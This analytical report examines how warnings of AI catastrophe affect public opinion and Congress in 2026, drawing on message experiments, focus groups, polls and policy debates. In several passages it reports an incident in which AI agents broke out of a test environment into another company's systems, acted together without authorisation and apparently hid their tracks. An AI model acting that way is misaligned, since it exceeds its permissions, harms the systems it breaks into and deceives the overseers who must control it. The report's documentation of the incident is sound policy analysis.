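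The story had the highest average, 1.88, and instrumental convergence had the lowest, 1.24. The differences could easily be chance. Also, 20 of the 100 readers were Wilson's friends and family, and people may say that a text changed their mind out of politeness. If a bigger study found the same order, it would suggest that campaigners can make loss of control more concrete without changing the subject. Trippenbach and colleagues tend not to separate making a risk concrete from changing the subject, because their everyday themes are also the ones people can picture.

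### Scientists, journalists and chief executives

Campaigners who warn bluntly about AI have relied on famous signatories since 2023, so it matters how much the messenger adds to the message. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested this with 2,142 Americans in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, a paper from the IZA Institute of Labor Economics in Bonn. Some participants read that AI helps the environment, some read that it harms the environment by using large amounts of electricity, and the rest read nothing. The text came from either a scientist or a journalist.

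Beliefs about AI's effect on the environment ran from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive), and the average without any message was 8.5.

| | Text from a scientist | Text from a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Brodeur and colleagues found that people's responses depended heavily on what the text said and hardly at all on who said it. The messenger clearly affected only one of the many outcomes they measured, people's preference for a refrigerator with AI in it.

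The messenger may still matter for other claims. The scientist and the journalist were both plausible sources on electricity use, and the claim was easy to believe. A Nobel laureate may make more difference when a claim sounds absurd or is one that a company would rather not make. The experiment also wasn't about extinction.

A less rigorous test from 2026 suggests that the messenger can matter when the audience already has views about him. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that the research firm Engagious ran with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants used dials to record their reactions to a script as they listened. In July the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals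 found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and writes that talk of catastrophic risks no longer seemed like fearmongering. Participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, but no longer seemed to treat them as a reason to dismiss the danger.

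Focus groups are small, and Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor any scores. The firm also changed other things between the rounds. In the August script, it added an admission that the risk sounded like Hollywood, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. The new story probably accounts for most of the improvement, but the test can't separate its effect from that of the other changes. If so, the result supports both the blunt campaigners, who think ordinary people will take catastrophe seriously, and their opponents, who think people need a concrete case first.

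### Do the results conflict?

The MaxDiff test and the Harvard survey addressed different questions, so their results don't contradict each other, even though extinction came last in the first and influenced people in the second.

| Study | What it compared | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 18 messages with one another | Which ones people find most and least compelling |
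| Kestin and Soares | The same people before and after an event | Estimated risk, confidence, priority |
| Johanna | Three articles and a comparison group | Perceived risk, policy support, intentions |
| Hou and colleagues | The same people before and after reading | Views of AI |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Two claims, two messengers and no message | Beliefs, policy support, intentions |
| Engagious | Two versions of a script | Reactions while listening, and comments |

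An invented example shows how both results could be true. Suppose 1,000 people come across two articles, one about jobs and one about extinction. The jobs article interests 600 people and changes the minds of one in 20 of those. The extinction article interests only 200 but changes the minds of one in five of those. The jobs article would easily win a MaxDiff test, but the extinction article would change 40 minds and the jobs article 30. Slightly different numbers would reverse that order, and nobody has measured the real ones.

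The two groups of converts would also want different things. A campaigner can't weigh 30 people newly worried about jobs against 40 newly worried about extinction without first deciding what to ask them for.

Even the ranking of everyday harms depends on how researchers ask. Clearer Thinking, which runs psychology studies, had people rate 16 worries about AI. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control rated highest, and the other 13 scored close together. The MaxDiff test didn't include any of the top three as themes, so a campaigner who relied on that test alone might never try them.

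Trippenbach and colleagues' prediction that most people will actively dismiss a stark message about death still conflicts with the studies described here. In those studies, people exposed to frightening material about AI became on average more worried, or at least more negative about AI. The best defense of the prediction is that all the participants had volunteered or been paid to pay attention. Whether people who come across the warning by chance would dismiss it is still an open question, and it is the most important one for anyone choosing a headline or a book title.

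### From children to catastrophe

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about everyday worries, such as jobs and children, will create demand for laws that also reduce the larger risk. A campaign about chatbots and teenage suicide, for instance, could lead to compulsory safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers, each of which could later help prevent loss of control. They compare this strategy to how air quality, biodiversity and energy security, once separate issues, became "the environment".

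They admit it may not happen. Legislators could respond with age limits for chatbots, voters could feel the problem was solved, and the companies could portray the campaign as a moral panic. Also, an auditor who checks how a chatbot talks to a distressed teenager has no particular reason to check whether it would resist being shut down.

There is a little evidence that worries about AI spread from one subject to another. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, people who read about AI's electricity use also became about 10 points more pessimistic, on the 200-point scale, about its overall effect on humanity. But people can come to think somewhat worse of AI in general without supporting a law on superintelligence.

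One of the two groups that Trippenbach and colleagues consider easiest to mobilise, the "World Guardians", also fits their strategy less well than they suggest. World Guardians are fairly affluent, a little older than average, and likely to vote and sign petitions. They don't feel that AI threatens their own jobs much, but they worry about future generations, AI in warfare and climate change, so they may not need a personal reason to care about extinction.

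In a single session, Engagious tested a script that went from present problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, to the Hugging Face attack, then to future catastrophes and finally to six proposals for government. The proposals included federal safety tests, compulsory incident reports, a way to switch AI off in a crisis and stronger controls on chip exports. After hearing the script, conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation, and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some liberals doubted that the government could enforce the rules, which is Witte's second stage again, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators.

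Participants in the July round had already supported all six proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaigner who wants safety tests and incident reports may therefore not need the argument about extinction, and may be safer starting with everyday harms. But none of the six proposals would ban superintelligence, and no study here tested whether people who are first concerned about jobs and children later support a ban.

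## 2026: incidents, resignations and sudden attention in Congress

In September 2026 dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action on a danger that Bengio and Russell had described to a Senate subcommittee three years earlier. The argument had barely changed, but in the meantime AI agents had broken into another company's systems and a researcher had given up shares to warn the public. An election was also two months away, and many voters were already angry about data centres.

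### From April to September

Some members of Congress were uneasy about AI well before the autumn. On 16 April a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI, soon after Anthropic had restricted access to a model called Mythos because it seemed able to hack banks and government agencies. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on Rep. Dave Min's website, describes the discussion. Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank that Omaar spoke for in 2023, said he didn't think AI was going to kill people, but he wanted the government to fund safety research. Other members raised deepfake pornography, energy use and data security, and one asked how congressional districts could attract AI companies.

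In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that the agents appeared to conspire to hide their tracks. The same month, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter that called on the industry to slow down and the government to step in. It deliberately echoed Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons.

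Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September, writing that those who develop AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before 2030. He had worked there for only four months and gave up his equity when he left, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control.

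Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* points out that Hinton had already estimated the risk at 10% to 20%, and that Amodei had said in 2025 there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". But Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, which may include repeat views, and many of the people who saw it had apparently never heard such figures. Axios suggests that researchers use a figure like 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty, while other people take it as a safety rating. Hardly anyone would board a plane with a one in ten chance of catastrophe, so the comparison explains the alarm well. But Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement, not a rate calculated from past crashes.

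Members of Congress responded within days. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the break-in and asked the company to answer 16 questions by 1 October. Blumenthal also wrote to the company. Their colleagues suggested a wide range of actions.

| Members | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Anna Paulina Luna (Republican) | A special session of Congress on AI |
| Ro Khanna (Democrat) | A federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation |
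| Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | A "kill switch" in AI systems that a person can operate |
| Chris Van Hollen (Democrat) | Urgent talks with China on guardrails and testing |
| Ruben Gallego (Democrat) | A select committee on AI |
| Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | A pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence |
| Amy Klobuchar (Democrat), Ted Cruz and John Thune (Republicans) | Rules on catastrophic risks |

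On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. Musk and Altman quickly supported him. AI-related shares fell around the world the following Monday, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026).

Sanders had arranged a closed briefing for members of both parties that week. The planned speakers were Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, as LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Four years earlier, machine-learning researchers had given Cotra's writing on AI risk low ratings and asked for less speculation. She had since helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, so she could describe a real incident to legislators.

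### Four explanations

The break-in gave campaigners a real accident to point to. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to the Senate from a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. The coalition cited the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers as proof of "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". That claim goes further than the evidence. The break-in shows that AI agents can leave a test environment and act together in ways their developer didn't authorise, but not that people could permanently lose control of such systems, which is the last of the six steps.

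Hawley focused instead on OpenAI's conduct, which he called "reckless", both in running the test and in failing to take precautions once it discovered the problem. A legislator can share that view without believing anything about the goals of AI systems. This probably made the incident more useful in Congress, because members could demand an investigation whether they saw corporate negligence or an early loss of control.

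It is harder to explain why about two months passed between the break-in and the rush of proposals. Sanger and Volz report that until the week of Coxon's resignation, many lawmakers had thought of AI only in connection with unpopular data centres. Most people in Engagious's August focus groups hadn't heard of the break-in. If the incident changed minds in Congress, it seems to have done so mainly after Coxon drew attention to the subject.

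The resignation may have added urgency to efforts in Congress to address AI risk, but it didn't start them. People close to the talks between Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune told the news site Semafor that the resignation was the main motive for their bill. But Thune had already told Reuters in July that the bill would address "catastrophic risks", according to The Indian Express. That same month, six House members from both parties proposed compulsory security audits for the most powerful models. Lieu and a colleague had also discussed a select committee with Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, the week before Coxon's post.

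Personal sacrifice can't be the whole reason people listened, because Hubinger kept his job and Axios still says his support made the warning "vastly more explosive". His seniority may have mattered more than any sacrifice. The warning was also surprising because it came from an employee while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Some people saw it as a blunder, and others made the familiar accusation that it was fear marketing.

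One senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, was unimpressed by either man. The member said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Blunt warnings evidently still hurt a speaker's credibility in private meetings, even in a week when they dominate the news.

The coming election gave members of Congress a reason to talk about AI, but the House had only four working days left before polling day to act on it. Many Democrats already described AI as something they would deal with in 2027 if they won. In Britain, a rough comparison, more than 70 MPs and peers called for a ban on superintelligence that month even though no general election was near. So legislators don't need an election to take up the subject, though this one may well have made American members more outspoken.

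Anger at the AI industry had been growing for much longer. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports a March poll in which 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities and 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, before Coxon resigned.

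Legislators who hear such complaints every week have less to lose by criticising AI companies. But Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* argues that opposition to data centres and fear of extinction are "two distinct channels", which seems right. Building a data centre in another state would satisfy somebody who objects to its noise, but not somebody who fears superintelligence.

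### Policy windows

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote on 9 September that "the AI policy window is open, for now." The idea of a policy window comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon wanted to know why politicians suddenly take up a subject they have neglected for years.

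In his account, problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently. Officials come to see something as a problem, often after a disaster. Specialists work on proposals for years, whether or not anyone in power is interested. Elections and changes in public mood alter what politicians are willing to do. A pressing problem or a political change can open a *policy window*, an opportunity for action. A new law becomes likely only if somebody can bring the problem, a proposal and the politics together before attention fades.

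In September 2026 members of both parties in Congress recognised the problem, but they had not agreed which of many proposals to adopt. The proposals were as different as a ban on superintelligence and a select committee. The public was worried, but the president opposed regulation and the session was almost over. By 16 September the opportunity to act before the election had "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

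On 9 September, the day after Coxon's post, California Governor Gavin Newsom's office announced that he had signed a law on independent audits of AI. The legislature had already passed it, so the resignation can't have inspired the law. LaCasse reports that Newsom signed two AI safety bills around this time, neither of which requires a kill switch. The broader bill he vetoed two years earlier had required one.

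Kingdon's account describes events better than it predicts them, because whenever Congress fails to pass a law, an observer can say afterwards that one of the three parts was missing. It does suggest, though, that campaigners would benefit from agreeing on a proposal before an accident or an election, since they can't arrange either.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

The four explanations can all be true, and each factor may have strengthened the effect of the others. Suppose that 10 members of Congress would call for action on AI in an ordinary week, 20 after a break-in alone, 20 after a resignation alone, and 60 after both. The break-in happened first, so it appears to have added 10 members and the resignation 40. If the resignation had come first, those numbers would be swapped. The later event would get most of the credit in either order, even though the two were equally important.

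Congress has experienced only a few of the 16 possible combinations of these four causes. In April 2026 there was anger about data centres and an election ahead, but no break-in or resignation, and members voiced concern without much urgency. In 2023 Hinton left Google to speak out, and the Senate held a hearing and a forum, though there was no comparable accident in the news. These comparisons suggest that neither public anger nor a prominent insider is enough by itself to produce a response like September's. But AI systems also improved enormously between 2023 and 2026, and that may have mattered more than any of the four causes.

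This limits what campaigners can learn from the episode. The September response fits two explanations equally well. A group that had spent years briefing congressional staff might conclude that its work had finally succeeded, while a group that had always favoured blunt public warnings might conclude that Coxon had proved it right.

### Denial, competition and the charge of panic

On 10 September, Trump told reporters that extinction did not concern him and that the United States was leading China "by a pretty good period". The following week he called the fears a "hoax". He evidently thought a slowdown would waste the American lead, though the lead could also be an argument for slowing down, since a country that is comfortably ahead has more room to do so.

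Trump's position affected people who privately disagreed with it. Michael Garcia, who had left the federal cybersecurity agency in June, told Sanger and Volz that officials feared "getting ahead of the president". He said technology executives sometimes phoned Trump to complain about a planned policy, which was then changed or dropped. Officials' silence is therefore only weak evidence that they found the warnings unconvincing.

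Trump had supported some precautions. He had earlier said he favoured kill switches, and in early summer he signed an order creating a voluntary 30-day safety review for new models. Sanger and Volz note that the order exempts open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt.

The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed the warnings at a defence conference. He described them as little more than fear of data centres and change, expressed in well-crafted tweets, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. He thought that competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with the government could address the risks. His department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic and was moving its classified work to other companies, which gave him a motive to belittle Anthropic's researchers. His description may well fit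 some of the public anger, but it doesn't fit Hubinger, whose job is to study how to control AI systems.

Other opponents questioned the origin of the warnings. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told Fox News that Coxon's warning was a coordinated operation "designed to scare the public". He and Cruz also shared posts in which people asked whether Coxon had worked with campaigning non-profits, some of which have ties to Anthropic staff, according to the Hindustan Times. Coxon said the decision was his own. If the warnings were coordinated, the number of people who spoke up that week would be less impressive, but what they said could still be true.

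PJ Media's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026) compares alarm about AI to the Salem witch trials and praises Trump for resisting it. The column reasonably notes that majorities have sometimes been wrong, and cites Edmund Burke's view that representatives betray voters when they follow public opinion over their own judgement. But like Omaar's comparison with the particle accelerator, its examples show only that some alarms are false.

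### What the polls measured

From 13 to 15 September, while the story was being widely covered in newspapers, the polling company Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico. Politico's summary, quoted by Common Dreams, was that "63% of Americans say AI could destroy humanity one day". The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) breaks that figure down into 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate risk. Another 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw none, according to Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*. The remaining 15% presumably didn't know.

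The largest group within the 63% chose the mildest of the three answers included in that figure, and only 37% chose one of the two stronger ones. The labels have no fixed meaning, so someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction could reasonably call that chance "moderate", "significant" or "very small".

Several other polls measured the same fear with differently worded questions. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll from early summer, before the break-in. The Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* on 30 September 2026, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos.

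| Poll | When | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | 29 May to 3 June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Politico | 13 to 15 September | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Politico | 13 to 15 September | A significant risk, or almost certain | 37% |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
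| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September | Very concerned | 38% |
| ABC, Post and Ipsos | October | A high risk of human extinction | 33% |

A campaigner could quote 73% and a sceptic 33%, and both would be accurate. The strongest answers are fairly close together, between 27% and 38%. Because no two polls asked the same question, the table doesn't show whether fear of extinction rose in September or faded in October.

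Quinnipiac repeated one question from March, when 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In late September, after the break-in, the resignation and three weeks of headlines, 53% thought so. At least on this measure, the events of September hardly changed what people think of AI, though they may have changed what people think it could eventually do.

People also remained more worried about other AI risks. In the October poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, and 65% saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. Quinnipiac found that 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. This is awkward for anyone whose main concern is loss of control, because more people worried about misuse even though the year's best-known incident involved agents acting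 on their own.

Support for a pause depends heavily on the alternatives a pollster offers. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that just under two-thirds of Americans supported an immediate pause in advanced AI until developers could prove it safe. In Politico's poll, 48% favoured a pause and 31% preferred continued development. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 47% chose to slow development while only 30% chose to stop it until somebody could evaluate its safety. The pause figure probably fell across the three polls because many people who accept a pause would rather have a slowdown, not because support collapsed during a year of accidents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

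The argument about competing with China persuaded fewer people than its prominence in Washington suggests. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development to a rapid effort to stay ahead of countries like China. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in October about 8 in 10 adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. But respondents in neither poll had to say whether they would accept a Chinese lead in order to keep AI under human control, which is the choice Trump and Johnson present.

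Jain's poll also shows that fear of AI had little to do with whether voters considered it a leading issue before September. It found that 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but 25% of all voters thought so and didn't rank AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who did both, or about 7% of those who expected extinction. This is only slightly higher than the 6% of all voters who ranked AI in their top two.

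### What remained by December

The talks between Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune had produced the most detailed attempt at a bipartisan law. Rozen reports that the law would have required AI companies to show that they take reasonable precautions against harm. Three weeks after Coxon's post, the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

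The White House instead chose a voluntary accord, which Trump signed in September with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord's main measures as internal and external auditors to assess safety. The companies publicly accepted that their work should be checked, but the accord gives nobody the power to punish a company that ignores it.

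Loss of control did appear in draft rules. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework that covers loss of human control and agents that escape secure testing environments, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a bill that Anthropic privately offered legislators. The bill would let the government ask a judge to block a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger could come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

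The word "imminent" may be a problem. Anyone who believes the fourth and fifth steps of the argument expects a capable system to hide its intentions, so it might be possible to show the danger only when it was too late to ask a judge. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill that House members introduced in the summer. As of mid-October, Congress had not passed a federal AI law.

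On 3 November Democrats won both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Lau and colleagues say voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI. The poll figure doesn't show what the mandate is for, because it combines AI with data centres. A voter who wanted lower electricity bills and a voter who feared extinction would both count towards the 56%. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that many of them were concerned about electricity bills.

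The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026) attributes the result to anger about prices and the war with Iran, and to concern about corruption. It says Democrats were planning to hold their first votes on health care.

The Senate also acted sooner on data centres than on AI more broadly. Senators left for the election without advancing a broader AI package, but on 9 November they voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres. This is some evidence that everyday grievances move legislation faster than fear of catastrophe does, although the bill would also change the rules on federal permits and may have won support for that reason.

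Even a united Democratic Party could not pass a law over Trump's veto on its own in 2027. If every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. With 259 and 56 seats, Democrats would need at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Cruz said he hoped the two parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. He opposed a select committee because it would take the subject away from the committee he chaired, and some incoming Democratic chairs were lobbying against one for the same reason.

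Members of Congress who worry about losing a race to China can support tighter controls on chips without accepting anything Coxon said.
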